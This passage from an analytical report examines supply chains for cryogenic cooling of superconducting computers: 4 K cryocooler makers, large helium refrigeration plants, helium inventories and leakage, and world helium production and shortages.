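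Bluefors has since expanded the Syracuse factory, increasing its capacity by almost 45% according to the company's *Opening Celebration of the Expanded Syracuse Facilities* (September 2024). A politician quoted in Bluefors' press release instead described the expansion as "nearly doubling" capacity for Cryomech coolers, with 35,000 square feet of new space. If that space is the 45% increase, the original building had about 78,000 square feet, which suggests that the lower figure measures floor area. Some of the new space also goes to dilution refrigerators, which Bluefors had not made in the United States before, so the lower figure is the safer guess for coolers.

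Bluefors (2026) announced on December 3, 2026 that the investment company DevCo had raised €1.1 billion to back it, with quantum infrastructure as the stated purpose. That much money could pay for several factories the size of the one in Syracuse, but the announcement is better evidence of what investors expect than of how many coolers Bluefors will make.

ULVAC, a Japanese maker of vacuum equipment, is a smaller competitor. In March 2025 it announced that it was developing a dilution refrigerator with input from IBM, using pulse tubes it makes itself (The Quantum Insider, *ULVAC Developing Next-Generation Dilution Refrigerator for Quantum Computing by 2026*). ULVAC said Japanese customers waited too long for foreign refrigerators and for repairs. It planned tests at IBM's quantum data center in Poughkeepsie, New York, and commercial deployment in early 2026.

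Advanced Research Systems in Pennsylvania and TransMIT in Germany also sell 4 K coolers, mostly to laboratories, and several Chinese companies make them too.

### How concentrated the cooler market is

Sumitomo's share can look like a near-monopoly or an ordinary lead, depending on which coolers one counts. In a March 2012 presentation, Sumitomo Heavy Industries (2012) claimed more than 95% of the market for MRI coolers and described itself as the only maker of Gifford-McMahon coolers with a Joule-Thomson stage. Both are the company's own claims and are 14 years old.

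*Cryocooler Market*, an anonymous summary of a report by the research firm Fortune Business Insights, puts Sumitomo's share much lower, at 17% of the market for all cryocoolers, which it values at $3.15 billion in 2025. But most of these coolers are not made for 4 K. Aerospace and defense buy 38% of them by value, largely to cool infrared sensors to around the temperature of liquid nitrogen. Healthcare accounts for only 24%.

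The summary also lists SHI Cryogenics Group, which is Sumitomo's own cooler business, as a separate company in second place with 14%. The two shares add up to 31%, or about $980 million, which would be roughly one-seventh of the whole Sumitomo group's sales. That seems high for one product line among so many, so the analysts may have counted some coolers twice.

| Market counted | Sumitomo's position | Basis |
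|---|---|---|
| Coolers for MRI, 2012 | more than 95% | Sumitomo's claim |
| Gifford-McMahon coolers with a Joule-Thomson stage, 2012 | only maker | Sumitomo's claim |
| All cryocoolers, 2025 | 17%, or 31% with its own subsidiary | market report |
| All 4 K coolers, 2026 | no public figure | – |

Only the last row matters for superconducting computers, and there seems to be no public figure for it. MRI uses most 4 K coolers, so if Sumitomo had kept its 2012 share of MRI, it would probably make at least three-quarters of all 4 K coolers. It may have lost some share to Chinese makers since 2012, but its share still seems likely to be well above half.

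The supply of pulse tubes is less concentrated, but buyers still have few choices. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Supply Chain Risk Mitigation for Scientific Facilities and Tools* (2022) found one American supplier and one foreign one, both with very long waits. Experts from the national laboratories called a lack of these coolers "a showstopper for many experiments". The American supplier was presumably Cryomech, which came under Finnish ownership ten months after the report. Its factory is still in New York, so US export law still applies to what it ships.

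### Why MRI dominates demand

An MRI scanner's magnet is a coil of superconducting wire, usually in a bath of liquid helium. Coolers in older scanners reached only about 10 K. They chilled the metal shields around the bath, which slowed the boiling but did not stop it, so hospitals had to keep buying helium. A 4 K cooler condenses the vapor into liquid, which drips back into the bath. Sumitomo calls this "zero boil-off" in its presentation. Nearly every scanner of this kind needs one cooler, which runs continuously for as long as the magnet stays cold.

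Other users, such as physics laboratories and makers of silicon crystals, buy far fewer coolers. Euler calls MRI "industrial" cooling because manufacturers mass-produce the scanners and hospitals care about uptime and running costs. The person operating the scanner usually knows nothing about cryogenics.

Sumitomo does not appear to publish its output, but two rough calculations give the scale of MRI demand. Makers had sold more than 40,000 Gifford-McMahon coolers for 4 K by 2015, about 20 years after Sumitomo started making them. If sales rose steadily from zero, they reached about 4,000 a year by 2015. The second calculation uses Terada and colleagues' estimate of 100,000 scanners. If each lasts 10 to 15 years, 7,000 to 10,000 scanners need replacing each year. That is probably too high for 4 K coolers, since some cheaper scanners use permanent magnets and need no cooling. Around 5,000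 new MRI coolers a year is a reasonable working figure, though it could be off by a factor of two.

This also casts doubt on the market report. Even at $50,000 each, 5,000 coolers would cost $250 million, a third of what the report attributes to healthcare. Servicing may explain part of the gap. At Sumitomo's 10,000-hour service interval, 50,000 scanners would need about 44,000 services a year. Many owners wait longer, but makers and independent firms must still rebuild several times as many cold heads as are sold new.

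### What an order for computers would add

A company that built 100 ten-watt machines in a year, each with five 2-watt Gifford-McMahon coolers, would need 500 coolers, about a tenth of what MRI uses. Sumitomo could probably fill that order by raising production slightly or by making some MRI customers wait.

Hybrid coolers would be harder to get. The same 100 machines would need 200 hybrids, and probably few are in use so far. Sumitomo already makes the pre-coolers in quantity, so the extra compressor and the low-temperature heat exchangers, which few other customers want, would limit supply. A buyer who could not get hybrids could use ordinary coolers instead, which would need roughly twice as much electricity.

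A buyer refused by the makers might also buy used equipment. Hospitals scrap thousands of scanners a year, and the cold heads often still work or need only new seals. Collecting 500 of them would be tedious, and their performance would vary. But a government trying to keep coolers from one company would find it much harder to monitor the equipment already in hospitals than a few factories.

### How quickly cooler output could grow

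Bluefors opened its expanded factory 18 months after it bought Cryomech. Sumitomo is richer and already has several sites, so it could presumably expand at least as fast. Making the coolers is mostly precision machining and assembly, followed by a test of every unit at 4 K. The supply of regenerator beads might slow expansion for a while, since few companies make them and China controls exports of some of the metals they contain.

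Deliveries have been slow in recent years. The Department of Energy reported long waits in 2022, after a rush of orders for quantum computers, and ULVAC was still complaining about foreign suppliers in 2025. There are signs of improvement. Bluefors now advertises that some preconfigured dilution refrigerators, which include a 4 K cooler, can be ready for results in four months. The company also opened a spare-parts hub in Syracuse when it expanded the factory.

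New makers have rarely started without experience in cryogenics. Sumitomo set up its cryogenics business in 1962 and began making 10 K coolers in 1983, according to SHI Cryogenics Group. Its 4 K Gifford-McMahon coolers followed in 1996 (1995 in the 2012 presentation), and its first pulse tubes in 2002. The step from 10 K to 4 K is easier today than that gap of 12 or 13 years suggests, because engineers can now buy the rare-earth regenerator materials that became available only around 1990.

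Much of the rest of Sumitomo's growth came from acquisitions. In 2002 it bought APD, a company in Allentown, Pennsylvania, that had been selling small coolers since the 1960s, and in 2004 it bought the cryogenics business of Daikin, a Japanese air-conditioning company. Bluefors also bought a cooler maker instead of developing its own coolers. These purchases reduced the number of independent suppliers and suggest that experienced companies thought it cheaper to buy the expertise than to develop it themselves.

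Patents do little to keep out new makers. They normally last 20 years, so those on the first 4 K models have expired. Newer patents, such as Toshiba's on regenerator beads, cover improvements that a new maker could do without.

Know-how is a stronger barrier. Cooling power depends on details such as valve timing and how the beads are packed, and a seal that works for a month may fail after a year. Sumitomo credited the quality of its third generation of 4 K coolers to experience with earlier models in the field. A newcomer cannot gain this experience much faster, because testing a cooler through one standard service interval takes 14 months, and a retest after finding a bad seal takes just as long.

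Hospitals would want several years of such data before they switched. A computer company might accept less, especially if it installed a spare cooler and could swap a failed one without stopping the machine. So an entrant could sell to computer companies before its coolers were good enough for MRI.

ULVAC is probably the best guide to which companies could enter the 4 K cooler market. It already made cryopumps, which are vacuum pumps that freeze gas onto surfaces at about 10 to 20 K and contain two-stage coolers much like the 4 K kind. A company with that background could probably sell a usable 4 K cooler in two to four years, while one without it would more likely need five to ten years or would buy a smaller maker.

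### Builders of large plants

Linde and Air Liquide have between them supplied the plants for most of the best-known projects, including eight for the LHC, three for ITER and one for PsiQuantum. Air Liquide's *Helium refrigeration around 2K* also lists SLAC and Jefferson Lab, an accelerator laboratory in Virginia, among its customers. If Air Liquide built both of SLAC's plants, it supplied nine of the 14 plants at the LHC, ITER, PsiQuantum and SLAC, and Linde supplied the other five.

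Linde builds its plants through a subsidiary, Linde Kryotechnik, in Pfungen, near Zurich. The subsidiary also makes hydrogen liquefiers. Air Liquide builds its plants at Sassenage, near Grenoble. Air Liquide's *Helium refrigeration around 4.5 K* advertises custom plants from 500 watts to more than 30 kilowatts, and the low end of that range overlaps with its standard models. Linde and Air Liquide are among the world's largest industrial gas suppliers, and both also sell helium.

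Statistics on market share are poor. MarketPublishers' *Global Helium Liquefier Supply, Demand and Key Producers, 2026-2032* gives Linde, Air Liquide and Quantum Design about 77% of the market for helium liquefiers, which turn helium gas into liquid. Quantum Design is a California instrument company that sells small liquefiers to laboratories. The report's category for larger machines starts at 80 liters a day. By Claudet and colleagues' conversion, making that much liquid takes about as much work as 14 watts of refrigeration, so the category includes machines hundreds of times too small for a data center. Linde and Air Liquide together probably have more than 90% of the market outside China for 10-kilowatt plants.

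### Turbines and compressors

The cold turbines are the hardest part to buy from anyone other than Air Liquide and Linde, which each make their own. The Department of Energy found no American source, although its national laboratories run some of the world's biggest helium plants. The market is tiny because a 10-kilowatt plant might need only four to ten turbines, and they rarely fail.

Compressors are much easier to source. Aerzen and Kaeser in Germany, Howden in Scotland and Mayekawa in Japan have all supplied screw compressors for helium. Most of the machines they sell are for other gases, so their factories would exist without helium customers. The aluminum heat exchangers come from perhaps half a dozen companies, which mainly serve producers of liquefied natural gas and oxygen. A surge in orders from those industries could delay a helium plant, but no single company controls the supply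 of compressors or heat exchangers.

### How many plants the world buys

Linde Engineering's *Linde Kryotechnik* counts more than 1,000 plants since 1932, when Linde supplied a helium liquefier to the university in Kharkiv, Ukraine. In its 2025 announcement of the PsiQuantum contract, Linde Engineering counted more than 500, presumably because it defined a plant differently. These totals average 5 to 11 plants a year, most of them surely small liquefiers for universities and gas companies. If Air Liquide delivers a similar number, the two companies together supply roughly 10 to 20 plants a year of all sizes, perhaps more in recent years.

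Refrigeration plants above 10 kilowatts are rare. The 14 at CERN, ITER, SLAC and Brisbane were ordered over about 30 years. Accelerators and fusion machines in Germany, Sweden, South Korea and elsewhere have others, so a fair estimate is one or two orders a year worldwide.

MarketPublishers' *Global Helium Refrigeration System Market 2026 by Manufacturers, Regions, Type and Application* lists about 902 helium refrigeration systems in 2025, at an average price of around $250,000, and factory capacity for about 1,000. By CERN's formula, even a 100-watt plant costs almost 1 million francs, so most of the 902 must be much smaller. The whole market in the report is worth about $225 million, enough to buy only about a dozen 10-kilowatt plants.

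The refrigeration plant for one 10-kilowatt superconducting data center would therefore be a normal large order. Ten in one year would be several times the usual demand, and the builders would have to hire and train staff before they could deliver. A plant for a 1-kilowatt machine would be much easier to supply, because Air Liquide sells one of that size as a standard product.

### How quickly plant building could grow

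Linde and Air Liquide are unlikely to add capacity before customers sign contracts. Scientific projects order plants irregularly, and a builder that hired for a boom could have idle engineers a few years later. A computing company could give them a reason to expand by ordering several identical plants, which would let the builder reuse one design and order parts in batches. With such an order, the two companies could perhaps double their output of large plants in two or three years, though the first customer would still wait about that long for its own plant.

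Large users can also do much of the work themselves. Michigan State University's Facility for Rare Isotope Beams (FRIB), a nuclear physics laboratory, designed and built its own helium plant. According to FRIB's *Large-Scale High-Efficiency Helium Liquefaction* (2026), the plant has run without interruption since 2018. The laboratory had unusually good cryogenic engineers, and it presumably bought its turbines abroad, since the Department of Energy knew of no American maker. A rich computing company could hire similar engineers and design its own plant, but it would still need to buy turbines from Linde, Air Liquide or a Chinese maker.

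Developing a turbine from scratch would take longer. Companies that make small high-speed turbines for aircraft have many of the right skills, and one of them could probably produce a working helium turbine in three to five years. Matching the reliability of existing designs would take longer still, because Air Liquide's advertised failure rate is so low that a company would have to run many turbines for many years to prove it had matched it.

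A buyer in a hurry could use piston expanders, which many helium plants used before gas-bearing turbines became standard. Fermilab ran them for years. They need more maintenance and electricity than turbines, and a 10-kilowatt plant would need many of them side by side. But an ordinary engineering company could build them, so a refusal to sell turbines would delay a determined buyer's machine and make it more expensive without preventing it from being built.

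## How much helium a machine holds and loses

A superconducting data center with a cold load of 10 kilowatts would probably hold between 2 and 9 tonnes of helium and lose less than a tonne a year. The world produced about 190 million cubic meters of helium in 2025, or roughly 32,000 tonnes, so filling one such machine would take at most 0.03% of a year's output. A 10-watt machine that ran on sealed cryocoolers would probably hold less helium than one gas cylinder.

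Suppliers measure helium in liters of liquid, cubic meters of gas, or tonnes. A liter of liquid weighs about 125 grams and becomes about 0.75 cubic meters of gas at room temperature, so a tonne is about 8,000 liters of liquid or 6,000 cubic meters of gas. These conversions fit the deliveries in ITER's *First steps toward commissioning*, which equates 4,600 cubic meters of gas with 750 kilograms and 25,000 cubic meters with 4 tonnes.

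### Sealed coolers

A cryocooler leaves the factory filled with pressurized helium gas. Sumitomo Heavy Industries' *Operation Manual SRDK Series Cryocooler* (2003) gives a pressure of about 1.62 megapascals, or 16 times atmospheric pressure, for a range that includes 1-watt and 1.5-watt models. Makers usually quote the pressure rather than the mass of helium, but the size of the compressor sets an upper limit on the mass.

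Bluefors' *PT420 Pulse Tube Cryocooler* describes a 2-watt model whose compressor measures 61 by 61 by 79 centimeters. An empty box that size would hold about 0.9 kilograms of helium at the cooler's highest filling pressure, and the hoses and cold head would add a little. Most of the compressor is motor, oil and heat exchanger, so the actual charge is probably 100 to 200 grams. The larger model in Bluefors' *PT425 Pulse Tube Cryocooler* removes 2.7 watts with the same compressor, so four could cool a 10-watt board with at most about 4 kilograms of helium, and probably less than 1.

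These coolers need very little make-up helium. Cryomech's *Cryocooler Installation and Operation Manual* says one advantage of the closed loop is that users don't have to add helium. Advanced Research Systems' *Closed Cycle Cryocoolers* says owners typically top up once every few years. Gas escapes mostly through mishandling, such as when a technician connects a hose badly or bends it too sharply. A safety valve also releases gas if the pressure gets too high.

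Cryomech requires helium that is 99.999% pure and warns that contamination often causes early failure. A standard 50-liter cylinder holds about 1.5 kilograms, enough to refill several empty coolers, so an owner could easily store a lifetime's supply.

### Open baths

One watt of heat boils away about 1.4 liters of liquid helium an hour in an open bath at 4.2 K. A 10-watt board would use about 330 liters a day, or 15 tonnes a year, far more than any sealed cooler holds. A 10-kilowatt machine would use 15,000 tonnes a year, almost half of world production.

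Laboratories that use open baths usually capture the vapor. The Institut Laue-Langevin, a neutron research center in Grenoble, uses more than 500 liters of liquid helium a day on its 42 instruments, about 13 tonnes a year. Mendes, Baudoin and colleagues report that the institute recovers 95 to 96% of this, so it loses 500 to 650 kilograms a year. A 10-kilowatt machine with the same recovery rate would lose 600 to 750 tonnes a year, so a large machine needs a closed plant.

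### Closed plants

The LHC and ITER are the obvious models for a closed plant of this size. *The LHC Cryogenic System and Operational Experience from the First Three Years* (Delikaris and Tavian, 2014) gives the LHC's total capacity as 144 kilowatts at 4.5 K and its helium inventory as 130 tonnes, or about 9 tonnes per 10 kilowatts. ITER will circulate 200,000 liters of helium, or about 25 tonnes, according to ITER's *Liquid helium production has started*. With 75 kilowatts of capacity, it will have about 3.3 tonnes per 10 kilowatts.

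By these ratios, a 10-kilowatt computer would hold 20,000 to 54,000 cubic meters of helium, or 0.01 to 0.03% of world production in 2025. But both projects cool large magnets, which account for most of their helium. According to Delprat (2016), of CERN's cryogenics group, the magnet sections hold 120 of the LHC's 130 tonnes, and the refrigeration plants and storage hold the other 10. Those 10 tonnes work out to 0.7 tonnes per 10 kilowatts.

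The LHC's magnets extend over about 24 kilometers. *Gaseous Helium Storage and Management in the Cryogenic System for the LHC* reports about 15 liters of helium per meter of magnet, which absorbs sudden bursts of heat. ITER's helium travels through two kilometers of insulated pipe, according to Air Liquide (2018). A 10-kilowatt computer could be as small as ten of imec's shoebox-sized computers. Removing 10 kilowatts of heat requires boiling about half a kilogram of helium per second, so even if the helium spent a minute inside the computer, the computer would hold only about 30 kilograms.

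A compact machine would therefore need roughly 2 tonnes: 0.7 in the plant, 1.2 in a 10,000-liter tank of reserve liquid, and perhaps 0.1 in the computer and its pipes. More than half is in the tank, whose size the operator can choose. An operator who wanted several hours of reserve at full load, or a complete backup plant, could easily end up back at 3 to 9 tonnes. Early estimates can also be too low, as was Barranco-Luque and Tavian's estimate of about 100 tonnes for the LHC.

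### How MRI makers cut their helium

MRI manufacturers have greatly reduced the amount of liquid helium in some scanners. A traditional scanner leaves the factory with 1,000 liters or more, according to *SHI's Two-Stage 4 K GM Cryocoolers*, a paper by Lei, Dunn and colleagues from Sumitomo's cryogenics business. In 2019 Philips introduced a scanner with 7 liters, permanently sealed inside, and in 2021 Siemens introduced one with less than a liter. Lei and colleagues attribute the change to helium shortages and rising prices.

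However, the bath kept the magnet's temperature steady and absorbed heat when the cooler stopped, which gave technicians time to repair the cooler. They could also cool a new magnet quickly by pouring in liquid helium. Without a bath, the cooler alone has to cool a new magnet and keep its temperature steady. Sumitomo developed its 2-watt RDE-418D4, which provides 20% more cooling than the previous model, partly for scanners without a bath. It also changed its compressors so that they need less maintenance.

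A designer of a 10-watt computer could make the same trade. If the cooler stopped, the chips would warm up within seconds because metals store so little heat at 4 K, but the operator would lose some computing time rather than a magnet full of helium. The method would not work at 1 kilowatt. An MRI magnet gives off so little heat that metal can conduct it to the cold head, but removing a kilowatt from a shoebox-sized stack requires flowing helium. Designers of large machines can still use narrow channels and small tanks to reduce the amount of helium, but not to a few liters.

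MRI also shows how large helium losses can be. Lei and colleagues cite a 2019 estimate that scanners account for about 20% of world helium demand, which would be more than 6,000 tonnes a year at today's production. Yet 5,000 new scanners with 1,000 liters each would hold only 625 tonnes. Even if the average scanner holds twice as much, most of the helium must replace losses. Many of these losses occur during shipping and servicing, when the cooler is usually off.

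### Where closed plants lose helium

The LHC lost about 900 kilograms of helium a month in 2022, or 3 to 4 kilograms a day for each plant, according to *First results of the cryogenics operation from the LHC physics Run 3* (Delprat, Bradu and colleagues, 2024). That is about 11 tonnes a year, or 8% of the 130-tonne inventory. In the same paper's chart, total yearly losses, including shutdowns and accidents, fall from 31% of the inventory in the collider's early years to between 9 and 11% in recent ones. *LHC cryogenics* (Brodzinski, Claudet and colleagues, 2017) gives 13% for 2015.

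Most of the loss is routine. Over seven and a half months in 2016, Delprat counted 13.4 tonnes of recurrent losses and 1.9 tonnes from identified accidents. Helium atoms are small and pass through gaps that hold back most other gases, so helium leaks from compressor seals, valve stems and pipe joints. CERN's crews repaired leaks on the main refrigerators during a long shutdown that began in 2013, and losses fell afterward.

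Purging and maintenance also use up helium. Before filling a new or repaired section, operators have to remove the air, typically by pumping it out and flushing the section with helium. They then vent the contaminated gas or purify it. Every compressor needs an overhaul after about 40,000 hours, and opening one releases any gas the crew has not pumped out first.

A quench, in which part of a magnet warms up and stops superconducting, can release helium much faster. The average quench of a main LHC magnet in 2021 and 2022 released 14 megajoules, enough to boil hundreds of kilograms of liquid helium. CERN normally recovers this helium. Safety valves open before the pressure in the magnet exceeds 17 bar and let the gas into a return pipe nearly 3 kilometers long, which holds it until the compressors can take it in.

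This protection failed in September 2008, when an electrical fault tore open the helium enclosure of some magnets. Physics World's *LHC loses liquid helium* reported a loss of up to a tonne on the day, and CERN later put the loss at about 6 tonnes. Superconducting logic stores far too little magnetic energy to cause anything similar, so one of the main reasons for the LHC's large pipes and tanks does not apply to it.

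Any plant risks losing helium in a power cut. When the compressors stop, heat continues to leak in and the liquid boils. The vapor goes into gas tanks, and if these fill, safety valves release the rest into the air. CERN's loss records include a separate category for a failure of its 400-kilovolt power supply. A computer's circuits would stop producing heat at once, but if 500 watts still leaked in, 1.2 tonnes of reserve liquid would take about 13 hours to boil away.

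Purchases are a poor measure of losses. Delprat and colleagues say the LHC needs seven 4.5-tonne containers of helium in a normal year. That is 31.5 tonnes, almost three times what it lost in 2022. Much of the difference is probably helium that CERN sends to outside storage each winter and then takes back. ITER (2026) plans to buy about 35 tonnes over four years from December 2026, but some of that will presumably go toward the first fill.

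### A fleet of 1,000 machines

The amount of helium would no longer be negligible for a thousand 10-kilowatt machines. Together they would match the peak speed of 10 to 200 million H100s, and their 4 K refrigerators alone would draw around 3 gigawatts.

| | Compact machine | ITER's ratio | LHC's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helium in one machine | 2 t | 3.3 t | 9 t |
| First fill of 1,000 machines | 2,000 t | 3,300 t | 9,000 t |
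| Share of 2025 world production | 6% | 10% | 28% |
| Make-up per year, at 10% of inventory | 200 t | 330 t | 900 t |
| Share of 2025 world production | 0.6% | 1% | 3% |

The estimate of make-up helium for compact machines is probably too low. Compressor seals leak at about the same rate regardless of how much helium is in the tank, so losses may depend more on a plant's cooling capacity than on its inventory. Scaling the LHC's 2022 losses by capacity gives 750 kilograms a year for a 10-kilowatt plant. The fleet would then need 750 tonnes a year, about 2.4% of world production, even if each machine held only 2 tonnes.

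The industry now installs one or two large plants a year, so it could not install the whole fleet at once, and it would have to expand enormously to do so even in ten years. On a ten-year schedule, the first fill would take 0.6 to 2.8% of world helium production each year. By the tenth year, replacing leaked helium could take as much as filling new machines.

The fleet's owners would be important helium customers, but they would use much less than MRI does. When a machine reaches the end of its life, its owner can pump out the helium and reuse it in the next one.

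### Recovery and storage

A closed plant needs a separate recovery system only for the gas that escapes during repairs, power cuts and other interruptions. The gas usually collects in a large flexible bag at atmospheric pressure, and a compressor pushes it into steel cylinders. A purifier then cools the gas to about the temperature of liquid nitrogen, which freezes the water and lets charcoal trap most of the air. The clean helium goes back to the plant.

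CERN has a central purifier and 14 piston compressors that can reach 250 bar (Perin, 2024, *Lessons Learned About Helium Cooling of Large Cryogenic Systems*). Good recovery also depends on tracking the helium carefully. The Institut Laue-Langevin weighs its liquid helium before and after use and has gas meters on every instrument, so its staff can quickly find where losses have increased.

Operators can store helium as gas or as liquid. Gas keeps for years in a steel tank without electricity, but at the 18 bar that CERN uses, a tonne fills about 340 cubic meters. At the ITER and LHC ratios, the whole inventory of a 10-kilowatt machine would fill five to 13 of CERN's largest gas tanks, which hold 250 cubic meters each. A tonne of liquid takes up 8 cubic meters. CERN has six liquid tanks that hold 14 tonnes each, and ITER's *Last cryogenic tanks from Europe* (2017) describes one that holds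 up to 20 tonnes.

Stored liquid helium slowly boils, so the owner needs either a running plant to condense the vapor or somewhere to put the gas. Delprat and colleagues found that rented containers, 90% full and disconnected from the plant, could hold liquid for about three weeks before the pressure rose too high. A computer operator would probably want both liquid and gas storage, with enough liquid to get through short failures and enough gas tanks to hold that helium if it boils. Turning the gas back into liquid is fairly quick. ITER's plants can produce 12,300 liters of liquid an hour, according to the engineering company Assystem, so they could liquefy all 25 tonnes in about 16 hours.

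### How long a machine could run without deliveries

CERN keeps a strategic reserve of 20 tonnes, according to Perin. At the 2022 loss rate, that would keep the LHC supplied for about 22 months if CERN did not share it with its other experiments. A 10-kilowatt computer that lost 750 kilograms a year could run for two years on a reserve of 1.5 tonnes, which would fit in two of CERN's large gas tanks or one 12,000-liter liquid tank. Without a separate reserve, the computer could run for about a year and a half on the 1.2 tonnes of emergency liquid, with less protection against failures as the liquid ran down.

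Sealed coolers could run for years, and they would have to stop for servicing long before they ran short of helium. By contrast, a 10-watt board in an open bath would empty a 10,000-liter tank in a month if none of the helium were recovered, or in about 20 months if 95% were recovered.

Normal delivery times are short by comparison. ITER expects liquid helium to arrive eight weeks after it confirms an order, and gas after four. But shortages have made large users more cautious. In the winter of 2022–23, CERN rented four extra containers to keep all of the LHC's helium on its own site instead of sending about 20 tonnes away.

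ITER's 2026 specification instead invites suppliers to offer "virtual storage", in which the supplier guarantees a certain amount of helium when the customer needs it. This saves the cost of tanks and could work well during an ordinary shortage. But it would be of little use to a computing company if the supplier's government ordered deliveries to stop, whereas the company could still use helium stored in its own tanks.

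## Where helium-4 comes from and why supply keeps failing

Nearly all the world's helium is a by-product of natural gas, and the United States and Qatar produced about three-quarters of it in 2025. Shortages began in 2006, 2011, 2018 and 2022. Another began in March 2026, when war stopped production in Qatar and cut supply by a third.

### How helium forms and collects

Underground helium comes from the decay of uranium and thorium. An atom of uranium-238 turns into lead in a series of steps, eight of which emit an alpha particle, the nucleus of a helium-4 atom:

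²³⁸U → ²⁰⁶Pb + 8 ⁴He + 6 e⁻

Thorium-232 emits six alpha particles as it decays to lead-208. Uranium and thorium decay so slowly that a cubic kilometer of typical granite produces only two or three liters of helium gas a year.

Helium seeps upward through cracks and pores, and most of it escapes into the air and eventually into space. Some collects under rock layers it can barely get through, such as salt. Those layers also trap natural gas, so drillers usually find the two together.

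Helium shortages have come from stopped plants and blocked shipping routes rather than from depleted reserves. Goodin (2026), in *Helium and Rare Gases*, the US Geological Survey's annual summary, puts recoverable helium in the United States at 8.5 billion cubic meters and identified resources elsewhere at 31.3 billion. Together that is about 200 years of output at the 2025 rate, although people extract helium at least ten times faster than the entire continental crust produces it.

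### From gas field to container

Natural gas usually contains less than 0.5% helium, according to Shah in *The Iran war may have triggered the next global supply shock*, an explainer from the investment research firm Edison. Qatar's gas contains only about 0.04%, too little to be worth extracting for the helium alone. But Qatar cools most of its gas to about −162 °C to make liquefied natural gas (LNG) for shipping. At that temperature methane is a liquid and helium is still a gas, so the LNG plant already does much of the separation.

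The leftover gas is a mixture of helium, nitrogen and some methane. Further cooling and distillation turn it into crude helium, which is 50 to 80% pure. The plant then burns off any hydrogen and passes the gas through beds of adsorbent that trap the nitrogen and other impurities. The product is Grade-A helium, which Goodin defines as at least 99.997% pure. To ship it overseas, the producer liquefies it with compressors and cold turbines much like those in a refrigeration plant.

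The liquid travels in vacuum-insulated containers that each hold about 4.5 tonnes and cost about $1 million. As the liquid slowly boils, the pressure rises until a safety valve vents helium into the air. Shah says this takes 35 to 48 days, about twice the three weeks that CERN's rented containers lasted, so Shah's figures probably assume good insulation and careful filling.

A normal voyage from Qatar takes about a month. Going around southern Africa adds 10 to 14 days, which leaves almost no time before a container starts to vent. Refilling a container that arrives empty and warm also wastes some of the new load, because liquid helium has to boil off to cool the steel.

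### Why higher prices bring little extra helium

At the 2025 base price of about $12 per cubic meter, Qatar's helium was worth about $750 million a year. Qatar's LNG plants can make 77 million tonnes a year, according to Zawya's *Helium prices soar as Qatar LNG halt exposes fragile supply chain*. At $500 a tonne, a fairly ordinary price, that LNG would bring in almost $40 billion a year. Doubling the price of helium would raise the site's revenue by about 2%. No gas company would expand LNG production for that, or keep a plant open for the helium when it had no way to ship the LNG.

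A gas producer that lets its helium escape could add equipment to capture it, but designing and building the equipment takes years. Companies also drill for helium directly, mostly where it occurs with nitrogen instead of natural gas. *Helium demand balloons as Mideast supplies deflate* (Krugel, 2026) describes such fields in western Canada. Their owners respond to helium prices but produce only a small share of the world's supply.

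Buyers respond weakly to prices too. Shah estimates that helium makes up about 0.03% of the cost of an advanced chip wafer, so a chip maker would hardly notice if the price tripled. When supply falls, the users who give up helium are the ones who can't pay or don't have a firm contract.

### Which countries produce it

Goodin gives these estimates, in millions of cubic meters:

| Country | 2024 | 2025 | Share of 2025 world output |
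|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 80 | 81 | 43% |
| Qatar | 64 | 63 | 33% |
| Russia | 17 | 18 | 9% |
| Algeria | 11 | 11 | 6% |
| Canada | 6 | 6 | 3% |
| China | 3 | 3 | 2% |
| Poland | 3 | 3 | 2% |
| South Africa | 0 | less than 0.5 | under 0.3% |
| World, rounded | 183 | 190 | |

The US figure includes some Canadian helium that American plants purify, so the two countries' figures may overlap slightly. Nearly all of the apparent increase in world output in the last row comes from rounding, since the individual countries add up to 184 million in 2024 and 185 million in 2025.

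Qatar matters more to importers than its one-third share implies because it uses almost none of its helium. The United States, by contrast, used 51 million cubic meters in 2025 and exported 38 million. Qatar produces all its LNG and helium at Ras Laffan, a coastal industrial city, and ships from there must pass through the Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and Oman.

US production is concentrated as well. Wyoming produces 20% of the world's helium, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026). That would be nearly half of US output, and most of Wyoming's helium comes from a single ExxonMobil plant.

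### Storage and the US federal reserve

Tanks can hold enough helium for a single site. The cheapest way to store enough for a whole market is to pump it underground into a salt cavern or an old gas field with a tight seal, but few places are suitable.

In *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*, Petroni and Orru count only three sites worldwide with large salt caverns for helium: Beaumont in Texas, one in Germany and one in Russia. Linde opened a cavern at Beaumont in 2025 with room for more than 3 billion cubic feet, or about 83 million cubic meters. If full, it could replace Qatar's output for almost 16 months.

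Linde's cavern was probably far from full when the war began. World supply exceeded demand by about 14 million cubic meters a year, so filling it would have taken six years even if Linde had bought the entire surplus. The gas companies do not publish how much helium their caverns contain.

The US government used to own a much larger store. It started a helium program near Amarillo, Texas, in the 1920s to supply airships, and by 1995 it had about a billion cubic meters underground, more than five years of world output at today's rate. The program had also run up a debt of $1.4 billion. A 1996 law required the government to sell the helium, and a 2013 law extended the sales because the original deadline could have cut off customers. In June 2024 the German gas company Messer took over the remaining helium, the storage field and the pipelines.

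The sale left out an important piece of equipment, the purification unit, which belonged to another private owner. The government's lease on it ended in August 2024 without a new agreement, according to USGS's *Helium* (2025). A court in Amarillo let Messer keep running the unit while the two sides negotiated, but they had not agreed by the end of that year. Goodin now lists the government stockpile as "None".

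Shah argues that privatization removed a buffer that could have helped in 2026, which is true of the reserve as it was in the 1990s. By 2024 the government had already sold most of the helium, so keeping the remainder would have helped much less. Congress's decision to sell the stock without replacing it mattered more than the sale to Messer 28 years later.

### The shortages from 2006 to 2023

Each of the four earlier shortages lasted between one and two years.

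| Period | Main causes | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2007 | New plants in Algeria and Qatar ran below plan while older plants had outages | The new plants improved, and the 2008 recession cut demand |
| 2011–2013 | Several plants had outages while the US reserve was shrinking | Qatar opened a second, larger helium plant in 2013 |
| 2018–2020 | The US government held its last helium auction for private buyers while demand was growing | The pandemic cut demand in 2020 |
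| 2022–2023 | A leak shut the US reserve's purification unit for months, and a fire and an explosion stopped Russia's new Amur plant | The US unit restarted in mid-2022, Amur restarted in 2023, and demand was weak |

A political dispute also briefly interrupted supply in June 2017. Saudi Arabia closed its border with Qatar, which had been trucking helium through Saudi territory, and Qatar shut its helium plants for a few weeks until it arranged to ship from its own port. That route solved the problem in 2017, but it goes through the Strait of Hormuz.

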